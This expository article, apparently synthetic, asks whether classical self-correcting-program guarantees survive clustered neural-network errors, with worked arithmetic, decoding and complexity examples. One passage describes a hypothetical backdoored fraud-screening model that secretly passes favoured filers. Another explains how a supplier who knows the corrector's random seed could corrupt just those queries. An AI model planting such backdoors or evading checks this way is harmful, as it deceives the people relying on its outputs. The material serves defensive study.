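# Do neural network errors break the assumptions behind self-correcting programs?

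## Self-correcting programs and neural network errors

In theoretical computer science, self-correction is a way of getting a reliable answer from an unreliable program. The problem goes back to *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1990). A user has a fast program that is right on most inputs and needs the answer for one particular input, but does not know whether the program gets that input wrong. For some functions, the user can run the program on random inputs that have a known relation to the original input, combine the outputs with a little arithmetic, repeat this several times and take the most common result.

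A neural network seems like a good candidate for self-correction because it is fast, usually right, and hard to inspect. But its mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of input, and it is not obvious that a guarantee from 1990 still applies when they do.

The *target function*, f, is the function that the program is supposed to compute. The *program*, P, may compute f incorrectly on some inputs. The user treats P as a black box, only sending inputs and reading outputs. The *error set* is the set of inputs on which P and f differ.

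The *error rate* is the probability that a randomly drawn input lies in the error set, and it is defined only for a given distribution of inputs. A calculator that fails on every negative number has an error rate of zero for a shopkeeper who enters only prices, and about one half for someone who draws numbers evenly from both sides of zero. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003), a summary of the 1990 work, includes the distribution D in the notation error(P, f, D), which is the probability that P(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn from D.

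Warmbrand lists drawbacks of the more familiar ways of verifying a program. A formal proof of correctness is nearly always more complex than the program and doesn't protect against faulty hardware. Trying every input is impossible when the domain is large. Comparing P with a second program helps only if the second program is correct, and a programmer who made a common mistake in the first may well have repeated it in the second.

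### The simplest corrector

A function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Multiplication by a fixed number is an example. It stays linear when the arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap round to zero on reaching some limit n. Linearity gives f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any r, and therefore f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). The corrector is that identity with P in the place of f:

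1. Draw r uniformly at random from the domain.
2. Ask P for its values at x + r and at r, and record P(x + r) − P(r).
3. Repeat with a new r each time, and return the most common answer.

Suppose that f multiplies by 7 modulo 101 and the user wants f(20), which is 39, but P is wrong at 20. The corrector draws r = 33 and queries P at 53 and 33. P returns 68 and 29, and the difference is 39. Another round might draw r = 90 and query P at 9 and 90. If P is also wrong at 9, that round yields a wrong value, but the majority vote across rounds still gives 39.

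The method works because when r is equally likely to be any element of the domain, so is x + r, whatever x is. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* give the example of bit strings, where adding a uniformly random string to a fixed one, bit by bit, gives another uniformly random string. The notes use a variant of the corrector, f(y) + f(x − y) with y random, and start from a program that is right on at least 7/8 of inputs. For single-bit outputs, where addition and subtraction are both *exclusive or*, *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states the corrector as g(x ⊕ r) ⊕ g(r), where g is the faulty program.

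Each question that the corrector sends to P is a *query*, and the distribution of those queries is the *query distribution*. In the linear case, each query taken alone is uniform over the whole domain, but the two queries in a round together depend on x, since anyone who sees both can subtract one from the other to recover x. This situation is called *uniform marginals*.

The identity f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) is an instance of a *random self-reduction*, a rule that computes f(x) from the values of f at random inputs, each of which, taken alone, is independent of x. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, give a general definition. It has k query functions, which turn x and a random r into inputs u₁, …, uₖ, and a recovery function p such that

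f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(uₖ)).

Each uᵢ must be uniform over the domain when r is uniform, but the uᵢ may be correlated. For the linear corrector, k is 2, the queries are x + r and r, and p subtracts the second answer from the first. A *self-corrector* runs such a reduction many times on P instead of f and takes a vote among the results.

A "corrector" that ignored P and computed f correctly by itself would satisfy the conditions so far. Warmbrand reports two further requirements that together rule this out. A corrector must be *different*, meaning that it does something measurably easier than computing f, and *efficient*, meaning that its total running time, including the calls to P, exceeds P's own by at most a constant factor. The linear corrector does one addition and one subtraction per round, so it is worthwhile only when f is harder to compute than those two operations.

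### Checkers, testers and correctors

Self-correction grew out of program checking. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) had described checkers a year earlier. *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size* (Kiwi, Magniez and Santha) describes a program checker as verifying whether a program has given the correct answer on a particular input. A checker can detect a wrong answer but doesn't provide the right one. A self-corrector does, provided that P is usually right, and that condition needs separate support.

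The support comes from a *self-tester*, an algorithm that estimates P's error rate on random inputs without a trusted implementation of f. For a linear function, the tester can draw random pairs x and y and count how often P(x) + P(y) fails to equal P(x + y). Warmbrand defines the tester formally with two thresholds. A program passes with high probability if its error rate is at or below the lower threshold, and fails with high probability if its error rate is at or above the upper one. Between the thresholds, either result is allowed. In the routine that *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes, the user discards a program that the tester rejects as buggy and runs an accepted program only through the corrector. Neither the tester nor the corrector depends on how P works internally, so both can be reused for any later program meant to compute f.

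Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published the journal version of their paper in 1993. Richard Lipton developed self-correction in the same years, in work that appeared in 1991. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) recounts his simple example, in which a program P is supposed to compute the identity function, f(x) = x, and the repaired program returns P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r. Lipton also gave a corrector for every low-degree polynomial. Gemmell, Lipton and Rubinfeld soon extended the method to polynomials over more general domains, such as the rational numbers, and remarked that self-correction is usually easy once a function has a random self-reduction.

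The reductions are older than the correctors. Erata and colleagues trace the first definition to a 1984 paper on encryption by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who wanted to show that certain schemes were hard to break on average if the underlying problem was hard in the worst case. Their argument is the contrapositive of the corrector's. If a program that succeeds on most inputs can be turned into one that succeeds on all of them, then a function that is hard on some inputs cannot be easy on most.

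### What a network's accuracy measures

A neural network is a function with many numerical weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down a rule for f, so on inputs unlike the examples the network returns whatever the weights happen to produce.

Developers usually report *test accuracy*, the share of correct answers on examples they held back from training. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so test accuracy estimates one minus the average error rate under the *natural distribution*, the distribution of inputs that the model was trained and tested on or that it meets in use.

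An average of this kind gives little information about any one input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the US tax authority buys a model from an outside company to screen tax filings for fraud. The model is 90% accurate on filings sampled at random from the US population, but the company has built in a secret list of favored people whose filings it always passes as honest. If the list is short, it barely changes the model's accuracy. Planted errors of this sort are called a *backdoor*. Goldwasser and colleagues use random self-reductions because a corrector can work around errors without first finding them.

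Errors also cluster when nobody has planted them. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, and it can lie very close to inputs that the model handles well. *Distribution shift* is a change in where the inputs come from, after which the old test accuracy no longer describes the model's performance. A model run several times on the same question may repeat its mistake, and separate models may make the same mistake, much as two programs by the same programmer can contain the same bug.

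These patterns threaten different parts of the method. An adversarial example makes P wrong on the input the user cares about, which is the case the corrector was designed to handle. Distribution shift is more worrying because the corrector itself causes it by replacing an ordinary input with uniformly random ones, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Shared failures undermine any vote over repeated answers to one unchanged question, but the classical corrector draws a new r for every round, so it does not rely on P to give varied answers to the same input.

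In writing about language models, "self-correction" usually has a different meaning. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using a language model to refine a language model's responses during inference, possibly with outside tools or knowledge. A self-corrector in the older sense sends P new random inputs and combines the answers itself, never showing P an earlier answer or asking for a critique of it.

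### Which assumption is at stake

In Warmbrand's account, the classical guarantee applies to a target function f, a distribution D and a tolerance ε for which a corrector exists. If error(P, f, D) is at most ε, then for *every* input x the corrector returns f(x) with probability at least 1 − β. The user can make β as small as they like by running more rounds. The probability is over the corrector's own random draws, not over x, so the guarantee holds even for an unlucky or hostile choice of x. It also assumes that P is a fixed program, whose error set is settled before the corrector draws its random numbers.

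This statement does not require the errors to be randomly placed, although some introductions to self-correction do place them at random. Goldwasser and colleagues explain self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of inputs, "chosen independently at random". Their corrector computes x + y by using P to compute x + u and y − u, with u random, and then to add the two results. This example needs random placement because the first query always contains x and so is not uniform over all pairs of numbers. If P were wrong on every addition that begins with x, it would be wrong on only one addition in n, but this could still spoil every round. Each of the linear corrector's queries is uniform over the whole domain, so only the size of the error set matters.

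A corrector therefore needs the network to have a low error rate under the query distribution. A network's developers have measured its error rate under the natural distribution, and either rate can be near zero while the other is near one. Suppose two networks are meant to multiply by a fixed number modulo ten billion, for users whose inputs all lie below 100,000. Those inputs make up one in 100,000 of the domain. The first network is right on all of them and wrong everywhere else. Its test accuracy is perfect, but a corrector would ruin that accuracy because nearly every random query would land in the error set. The second network is wrong on every input below 100,000 and right on all the rest, so its test accuracy is zero, but a corrector would fix almost all of its errors.

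Both networks' errors form solid blocks instead of being scattered at random, but the corrector fails on one network and succeeds on the other. For functions that have a random self-reduction, whether the guarantee carries over to real networks therefore depends on how often a trained network errs on the corrector's queries.

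## Why the correction guarantee holds wherever the errors lie

The classical guarantee has a short proof that doesn't depend on where the errors lie. Suppose that f has a random self-reduction with k queries, each individually uniform over the domain, and that the program P is wrong on a fraction ε of the domain. The user wants f(x) for a particular x.

### One trial, then a vote

A trial is a single run of the reduction with P in the place of f.

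1. The first query is equally likely to be any element of the domain. The chance that it lands in the error set is therefore the size of that set divided by the size of the domain, which is ε. A solid block of errors is exactly as easy to hit as a thin scatter of the same size.
2. The same is true of every other query.
3. The chance that at least one of k events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This rule, the *union bound*, holds however the events depend on one another, so the chance that any query lands in the error set is at most kε.
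4. If no query lands there, P has returned the true value of f every time, and the recovery function turns those values into f(x).

A trial therefore fails with probability at most kε, for any x and any arrangement of the errors. *Randomness and Computation* (Rubinfeld and Chronis, 2006) gives the example of a program for f(x) = x that is right everywhere except at 3, where it returns 2. To correct it at 3, the user draws a random y and adds the program's values at y and 3 − y. Only y = 3 and y = 0 give a wrong sum, and each is drawn with probability ε, so a trial fails with probability exactly 2ε.

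The vote works if kε is below 1/2. Each trial uses new random numbers, so the trials fail independently, and the majority can be wrong only if at least half of them fail. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected value, then gives, for t trials,

Pr[wrong answer] ≤ exp(−2t(1/2 − kε)²).

To push this below β, t must be at least ln(1/β) / (2(1/2 − kε)²). For a one-in-a-million chance of error, that is 33 trials when kε is 0.04, 111 when it is 0.25, 691 when it is 0.4 and about 69,000 when it is 0.49. The number of trials does not depend on the size of the domain. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026), in *Randomness and Computation*, do the same calculation for a linear function and a program that is right on 7/8 of inputs. Each trial uses two queries and is right at least 3/4 of the time. Their bound requires about 10.4 ln(1/β)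 trials, while Hoeffding's requires 8 ln(1/β).

The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows x and has read the corrector's code chooses the error set, as long as the adversary keeps the set small and chooses it before the corrector tosses its coins. This is because all the randomness comes from those coin tosses.

### Multiplication modulo 101, split two ways

The condition "each uniform over the domain" is easy to get wrong in practice. Suppose P multiplies two numbers modulo 101 but treats a first factor of 7 as 8, so it returns 8y instead of 7y. P is then wrong on every pair whose first factor is 7, except 7 × 0, where both formulas give zero. That makes 100 errors among the 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs, or about 1%. On a grid with one row for each first factor, all the errors are in one row.

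The user wants 7 × 20, which is 39 modulo 101. Asked directly, P returns 59.

A *two-sided split* breaks up both factors at random. With r and s drawn uniformly,

xy = rs + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + (x − r)(y − s).

If r is 33 and s is 50, the four queries are (33, 50), (75, 50), (33, 71) and (75, 71). P returns 34, 13, 20 and 73, which sum to 140, or 39 modulo 101. Each of the four pairs, taken alone, is uniform over the grid, so the union bound caps the failure rate of a trial at 4 × 100/10,201, or 3.9%. The true rate is about 2%, because a trial goes wrong only if r or 7 − r equals 7, which happens for two of the 101 values of r. The bound overcounts because the bad queries come in pairs. If r is 7, for example, two of the four queries have 7 as their first factor. With eleven trials, the chance of a wrong vote is under 1% by Hoeffding's inequality and about one in 40 million by an exact count.

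A *one-sided split* leaves the first factor alone:

xy = x(y + r) − xr.

This identity also holds, r is just as random, and each trial needs two queries instead of four. But both queries now have 7 as their first factor. P returns 8(20 + r) and 8r, and their difference is 160, or 59 modulo 101, for every r. Every trial gives the same wrong answer, so running more trials does not correct the vote.

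The one-sided split does not contradict the theorem, because its queries are uniform only over row 7, where P's error rate is 100/101. The split can still work for some programs with errors in that row. If P had added 1 to each product there, for example, the subtraction would have cancelled the errors. But a guarantee must also cover programs whose errors do not cancel.

If the same 100 errors are scattered over the grid at random, each row gets about one. The one-sided split can tolerate up to 25 errors in a row of 101, since the combined probability that its two queries fail is then just under 1/2. The chance that any row receives 26 or more is below one in 10²⁴. So the one-sided split also has a guarantee, but only under an assumption about how the errors are placed. Unlike the two-sided split, which needs errors to be rare over the whole grid, the one-sided split needs them to be rare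 in the row the user cares about, and random placement is one way to get that.

Warmbrand reproduces a two-sided corrector for modular multiplication from the 1990 paper. It runs 12 ln(1/β) trials and assumes that P is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, so that the four calls to P in a trial are all correct at least 3/4 of the time. The corrector does not randomize the modulus R, which is a third input to P. If a program handled most moduli well and one badly, the corrector would not help at the bad one. The accompanying self-tester therefore takes R as an input and tests P at that modulus.

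### An example that does need random errors

The modular addition example in Goldwasser and colleagues is one-sided. Its corrector uses P to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the two results. On a grid of number pairs, the first query always lies in row x and the second in row y. If those two answers are right, the last query lies on a fixed diagonal, because x + u and y − u always sum to x + y. Each query is therefore limited to n of the n² pairs, which is why the example needs its errors to be placed at random.

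With that placement, the example is correct as stated. Three queries with an error rate of 15% each give a union bound of 45%, just under the limit of one half. After s rounds, the stated chance of error is e^(−Ω(s)) + e^(−Ω(n)), where Ω(s) means "at least a constant times s". The first term comes from the vote and shrinks as the user runs more rounds. The second covers the chance that the random placement put too many errors on the lines that matter for x and y, which more rounds cannot fix. The bound for uniform queries does not have this second term.

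The addition example needs the assumption about random errors because it leaves all the arithmetic to P. A corrector could avoid that assumption with uniform queries, by asking P for (x + r) + (y + s) and for r + s, then subtracting. But computing x + r is already an addition modulo n, and a corrector that could do it would not need P. The backdoor defenses in the same paper do not need the assumption, because they query the model at correlated random points, each distributed like the data.

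### What the proof uses

Because P must be fixed, its answer to a query cannot depend on x or on earlier queries. A program that remembers queries could compute x from them and return errors tailored to x. P may be randomized as long as it uses fresh randomness for every call, and ε is then an average over that randomness as well as over the inputs.

Each query, taken alone, is assumed to be uniformly distributed, though the argument doesn't strictly need this. If the i-th query has distribution Dᵢ, a trial fails with probability at most error(P, f, D₁) + … + error(P, f, Dₖ). Uniform queries are convenient because their distribution is the same for every x, so a single measurement of P's error rate covers every input.

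The product kε must be below 1/2, so a two-query reduction tolerates error rates below 1/4, and a four-query reduction tolerates rates below 1/8. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a trial in the modulo 101 example failed half as often as the bound allowed.

Finally, the corrector's random choices must be fresh in each trial and unpredictable to the program's supplier. If the corrector used the same r in every trial, the vote would only repeat one result. Predictable choices are worse, because a supplier who knew the seed of the random number generator could compute the corrector's queries for a chosen x in advance and corrupt only those answers. For a two-query corrector with 111 trials, that is at most 222 inputs, too few for any test of average accuracy on a large domain to detect.

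### Raising the tolerable error rate for polynomials

The condition on kε requires a lower error rate for polynomials of higher degree. To correct a polynomial f of degree d over a finite field F, a user can pick a random direction r and query P at x + r, x + 2r and so on, up to x + (d + 1)r. Along this line, f is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most d. The d + 1 values determine this polynomial, and evaluating it at the start of the line gives f(x). All d + 1 answers have to be right, so P may be wrong on at most about 4.5% of inputs at degree 10 and about 0.5% at degree 100.

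*Learning Polynomials with Queries*, by Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan, traces how this limit rose. The earliest correctors tolerated an error rate on the order of 1/d, where d is the polynomial's degree. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues raised the limit to almost 1/4 in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991), and Gemmell and Sudan raised it to almost 1/2 in 1992. Both of these later limits apply to fields much larger than d, and neither shrinks as d grows.

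The corrector can tolerate some wrong answers because it collects many more values than it needs and looks for the low-degree polynomial that fits most of them. A decoding algorithm from the 1980s finds this polynomial efficiently, whereas trying every subset of the values would take far too long. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Berlekamp-Welch Algorithm* works through a case with a field of q elements and an unknown polynomial g of degree below q/100. The user has a reported value v(a) for every a in the field. At least 51% of these values equal g(a), but the user doesn't know which.

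1. Find polynomials A and B, each of degree at most q/2 and not both zero, such that A(a) + B(a)·v(a) = 0 at every a, including the places where v is wrong. This gives q linear equations in more than q unknown coefficients, so a solution always exists.
2. Replace v by g. The polynomial A + B·g has degree below q/2 + q/100, which is 51% of q. It is zero wherever v and g agree, which is at 51% of the points or more.
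3. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree. So A + B·g is zero everywhere, and g = −A/B.

In the lowest-degree solution, the roots of B are exactly the points where v is wrong, so the algorithm finds the errors as well as the polynomial.

Decoding along a straight line gives the limit of almost 1/4. On an average line through x, a share ε of the values is wrong, but errors can bunch together on some lines. Errors at slightly more than half of the points on half of the lines through x take up only about a quarter of the domain, yet they make half of all trials fail. Curves prevent this. If the corrector queries P at x + ar + a²s for many values of a, with two random directions r and s, any two queries are independent. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of wrong answers on a curve then stays close to ε, wherever the errors lie.

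Along the curve, f has degree up to 2d instead of d, but this makes little difference if the corrector makes enough queries. For example, with a polynomial of degree 10, a program that is wrong on 40% of inputs, and 1,000 queries per curve, an average of 400 answers will be wrong, and the decoder can correct up to 489. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of more than 489 wrong answers is below 3%. Plain interpolation would need only 11 queries per trial, but at that error rate it would almost always fail if the errors were independent.

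No decoder can guarantee the right answer once P has so many errors that more than one function could be f. A self-corrector uses only P and the fact that f belongs to some class, such as the linear functions or the polynomials of degree d, and it returns the member of the class closest to P. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong prove that for linear functions the closest member is unique when ε is below 1/4. If two different linear functions each agreed with P on more than 3/4 of inputs, they would agree with each other on more than half. Their difference h would then be a linear function that is zero on more than half of inputs but nonzero at some y. But h(x) + h(y − x) = h(y), so h cannot be zero at both x and y − x. Pairing each x with y − x shows that h is zero on at most half of inputs, which is a contradiction.

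For linear functions on bit strings, no corrector can guarantee the right answer once the error rate reaches 1/4. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. A program can match the first function on half of those strings and the second on the other half, so its error rate is 1/4 whichever function is the target, and a corrector cannot tell which one is. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) gives a corrector that tolerates error rates close to 1/4 in a harder setting, where the inputs are strings of zeros and ones but the coefficients may come from any field. Adding two such strings in ordinary arithmetic can produce a 2, which is not a legal input, so the two-query trick does not generally work. The corrector instead needs roughly log n queries for strings of length n, which the paper shows is close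 to the minimum. A follow-up, *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues), extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree.

### When most answers are wrong

Two different low-degree polynomials over a large field agree on few points, so the highest correctable fraction of errors is close to 1/2. Correction cannot be guaranteed at 1/2 itself. As MIT OpenCourseWare points out, a table of values could match one polynomial on half of the points and another on the other half, and nothing in the table would show which was the original.

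Past that point, a user can still ask for every candidate, which is called *list decoding*. Sudan showed in 1997 how to list all polynomials of degree up to √q/200 that agree with a table on at least 1% of its points. His method resembles Berlekamp and Welch's, but the auxiliary polynomial Q(a, y) can contain higher powers of y. The same root count shows that y − g(a) divides Q for every g on the list, so factoring Q finds them all. Goldreich and colleagues do this for polynomials in many variables when the fraction of inputs on which P is right is on the order of √(d/|F|) or more, but their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the degree.

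The user needs some outside information to choose the right polynomial from the list. A trusted value of f at one random point usually rules out any given wrong candidate, since two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of points. Goldreich and colleagues also identify a case where the user doesn't need this information. If an enemy chooses which inputs are wrong but the wrong values are random, then with high probability only the true polynomial fits well enough to appear on the list. This case doesn't include the program that misreads 7 as 8, because its wrong answers in row 7 aren't random and themselves form a consistent multiplication table.

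For matrix multiplication, the corrector doesn't need most trials to be correct, because it can check each answer quickly and keep running trials until one passes. To test whether C is the product of A and B, Freivalds' algorithm draws a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. The two-sided split for matrices uses four queries, like the split for numbers, so the check relaxes the requirement from 4ε < 1/2 to 4ε < 1. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) gives the matching accuracy of 3/4 as the requirement of the older reduction.

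Below that accuracy, where the errors lie can matter again. Asadi and colleagues describe a program for matrices of zeros and ones, with arithmetic modulo 2. It multiplies correctly if the top-left entry of A is 0 and returns the zero matrix if that entry is 1, so it is right on at least half of its inputs. But if A has a 1 in that corner, any matrices that sum to A must include one with a 1 there too, and the program fails on that matrix. Splitting alone therefore can't correct the program, however many random splits the user tries.

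The repair in this example is to flip the corner entry to 0, let the program multiply the altered matrix by B, and then undo the change by subtracting the first row of B from the first row of the result. Asadi and colleagues generalize this kind of repair using additive combinatorics, the study of how sums of elements from a set behave. To simplify, suppose that for the given A the program is right on a share α of the possible matrices B. A probabilistic version of Bogolyubov's lemma then guarantees a large subspace of matrices, each of which can be randomly split into four pieces that the program handles correctly with probability at least α⁵. If a matrix is outside the subspace, the corrector adds a random low-rank matrix, which may move it into the subspace. Multiplying A by a low-rank matrix takes little computation, so the corrector can subtract the effect of the shift afterwards. The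 corrector can do all this without locating the subspace, because Freivalds' check detects when an attempt has worked.

The resulting theorem turns a matrix multiplication program that is right on any fixed share α of inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. The new program is slower by a constant factor, which can be very large. For a program that is right 1% of the time, α⁵ is one in ten billion. Over large fields the slowdown is on the order of 1/α⁴, which is 100 million, before dividing by the permitted probability of failure. Such a slowdown is acceptable in a proof that multiplication is about as hard on a small share of inputs as on all of them, but it makes the method of little use to someone with an inaccurate program. The method also depends on the check. Asadi and colleagues note that the method extends to other linear problems that have an efficient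 verifier, and they leave open whether ordinary algorithms for those problems can do without one.

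## Which functions have a random self-reduction

A corrector can recover f(x) from values at random inputs only if some rule relates the values of f at different inputs. The linear corrector and the two-sided split for multiplication both use such rules. Multiplying by a fixed number is a polynomial of degree 1, and multiplying two numbers is a polynomial of degree 2. Polynomials of higher degree also have random self-reductions.

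### Polynomials and the permanent

A finite field is a finite set of numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the numbers modulo a prime. Every polynomial of degree d over a finite field with more than d + 1 elements has a random self-reduction with d + 1 queries, which works by interpolating along a random line, as described earlier. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow (1993) credit Lipton with first stating this construction for polynomials and trace it to Beaver and Feigenbaum, who used it to hide a question from the machines answering it.

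The permanent of a matrix is one function with a random self-reduction. Its formula is the determinant's with every minus sign changed to a plus, so a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. Suppose the user wants the permanent, modulo 101, of the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The right answer is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

1. Draw a random matrix R, say with rows (5, 60) and (17, 33).
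2. Query P at M + R, M + 2R and M + 3R. If P is right each time, it returns 48, 32 and 63.
3. Along the line M + tR, the permanent is a quadratic G(t). Every quadratic satisfies G(0) = 3G(1) − 3G(2) + G(3), so the user computes 144 − 96 + 63 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101.

Each of the three queried matrices, taken alone, is uniform over all 2 × 2 matrices modulo 101. The permanent of an n × n matrix has degree n, so the reduction needs n + 1 queries. For ordinary integers, Feigenbaum and Fortnow run the reduction modulo several primes and combine the remainders.

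The permanent is a good target for correction because it is hard to compute, while the corrector only has to add matrices and interpolate. An efficient algorithm for the permanent would also let us efficiently count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Polynomials also give a partial result for every yes-or-no function of n bits. On inputs of 0 and 1, *and* equals xy, and *exclusive or* equals x + y − 2xy. Every such function agrees on all bit strings with a polynomial of degree at most n, which has a reduction with n + 1 queries. But those queries are random field elements, and a program for the original function accepts only bits. Feigenbaum and Fortnow overcome this limitation for some extremely hard problems, such as the hardest ones solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A program for one of these problems can also be used to compute the problem's polynomial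 extension.

### Reductions with a single query

The discrete logarithm needs only one query. To find a from y = gᵃ in a cyclic group with generator g, the user multiplies y by gʳ for a random r, asks P for the logarithm of the result, and subtracts r from the answer. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the discrete logarithm, the permanent, and certain lattice problems among those with worst-case to average-case reductions. Goldwasser and Micali wanted reductions of this kind for encryption.

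Another single-query reduction applies to a task on which researchers train neural networks. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, train small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to multiply a sequence g₁, …, gₙ of elements of a finite group, such as permutations of five objects. To correct such a network, a user can draw random group elements h₁, …, hₙ and send it the sequence

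g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, …, hₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙhₙ.

The neighboring h's cancel in the product, which leaves the desired answer times hₙ. The new sequence is uniform over all sequences of length n, whatever the original was. He and colleagues also draw their inputs uniformly by default, so the corrector would query the network on the distribution it was trained on.

The masking takes about 2n multiplications, and computing the product directly takes only n − 1, so the corrector saves no arithmetic. But it can do all the masking in parallel. For one group of 60 permutations, He and colleagues cite a proof that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size does noticeably better than guessing on long sequences. Correction would also help their networks little, because those that wrote out the running product solved every length tested, and the accuracy of those that answered immediately fell towards chance as the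 sequences grew.

### Searching for reductions automatically

Experts found these reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues built Bitween, a system that searches for them by running an implementation of f.

1. Bitween starts from a few possible queries, by default x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r.
2. It draws random values of x and r and records the program's output at each query. The queries within a sample are correlated because they share x and r.
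3. It multiplies these outputs together in every combination up to degree 2 or 3. Linear regression then looks for a weighted sum of the products that matches a chosen output in every sample.
4. It drops products with small weights, fits again until few remain, and rounds the weights to simple fractions.
5. A computer algebra system checks the resulting identity.

From 15 samples, Bitween found a reduction for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function often used inside neural networks:

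σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

The sigmoid function σ has a random self-reduction, which Erata and colleagues believe is the first known for this function. It recovers σ(x) from σ(x + r) and σ(r), where r is random. This works because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, and eˣ is eˣ⁺ʳ divided by eʳ. With x = ln 2 and r = ln 3, for example, the two queries return 6/7 and 3/4, so eˣ = 6/3 = 2 and σ(x) = 2/3.

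On a benchmark of 80 functions, the regression version found reductions for 43, or 54%. In a second version, a language model proposes new queries and uses the regression and the algebra checker as tools. With Claude Opus 4.1, this version found reductions for 64 functions, or 80%. For example, it found f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)) for f(x) = exp(x²), a function for which the default queries had yielded no reduction. Without the tools, the same language model covered 64% of the functions and proposed 172 identities that failed the algebra check, compared with 26 with them.

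The benchmark consists of short formulas, such as logarithms, trigonometric functions and the activation functions inside networks, so these figures don't estimate how many of the tasks given to neural networks have reductions. Erata and colleagues took some of the formulas from earlier work on self-testing and functional equations, where identities were already known. An ordinary computer can evaluate nearly all of them accurately. The algebra checker also needs a formula to work with, and nobody has one for recognizing a face or summarizing a contract. A reduction for the sigmoid doesn't correct a network that contains sigmoids, because the network's mistakes come mostly from its learned weights.

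Some of the identities also don't meet the paper's definition of a reduction, which requires each query to be uniform over the whole domain. For inputs between −10 and 10, even x + r is not uniform, because it can leave the interval. The problem is more serious for f(x + r, y + r) = f(x, y), which the paper lists as a reduction for softmax, a function that converts scores into probabilities. Adding r to both scores keeps their difference the same, so if a program is wrong whenever the scores differ by 3, every query for such an input will be wrong too.

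### The barriers for NP-complete problems

There is strong evidence that ordinary correctors do not exist for NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems in NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. One NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow consider reductions that make at most polynomially many queries and are *non-adaptive*, meaning they choose every query before seeing any answer. Each query's distribution may depend only on the length of x, but it doesn't have to be uniform. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that if any NP-complete problem has such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists expect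 every level to be different.

The proof uses the supposed reduction to convince a skeptic that a formula has no solution, a fact that normally has no short proof. The skeptic runs the reduction many times on the formula and sends all the queries to an expert, who must prove every "yes". The expert can therefore lie only by answering "no" to a query that has a solution. But the queries have the same distribution for every formula of that length, so the skeptic can be told in advance what share of the answers should be "yes". If the expert lies often enough to spoil every run, that share will be too low and the skeptic will notice.

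That argument fails if the query distribution depends on x even slightly. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) removes this restriction by showing that the hierarchy also collapses if an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive corrector, however its queries depend on x. The corrector must work for every program whose error rate is at most 1/nᶜ, where n is the input length and c is some constant. The error rate can be measured under the uniform distribution or any other that an efficient algorithm can sample.

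Their proof relies on the corrector tolerating badly placed errors. In the uniform case, a query is heavy if the corrector, given x, is at least α times as likely to make it as a uniform draw would be. At most a fraction 1/α of all inputs can be heavy. If α is large, a program that wrongly answers "no" on all of them still has a low error rate, so the corrector must still work with that program. The skeptic can then treat every heavy query as a "no" and use a version of the earlier argument on the rest.

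Neither theorem rules out correctors that choose their queries adaptively over many rounds. Feigenbaum and Fortnow extend their result only to a number of rounds proportional to log n. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that the barrier for non-adaptive black-box reductions still holds. The main progress has come from methods that do more than query a program. In 2021 Hirahara proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, they can all be solved on every input in time 2^O(n/log n). That bound is only slightly better than exponential time, and the proof assumes good average-case algorithms for the whole hierarchy, so the result is little help to someone with a single unreliable network.

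### Image labels and open-ended questions

A simpler obstacle for image labelling is that nearly all images with uniformly random pixel values look like static. The correct label for almost every query is therefore "nothing recognizable", which gives the user no information about the original picture. A recovery rule that still produced the right label would have to work it out from the original picture, so it would already be an image classifier.

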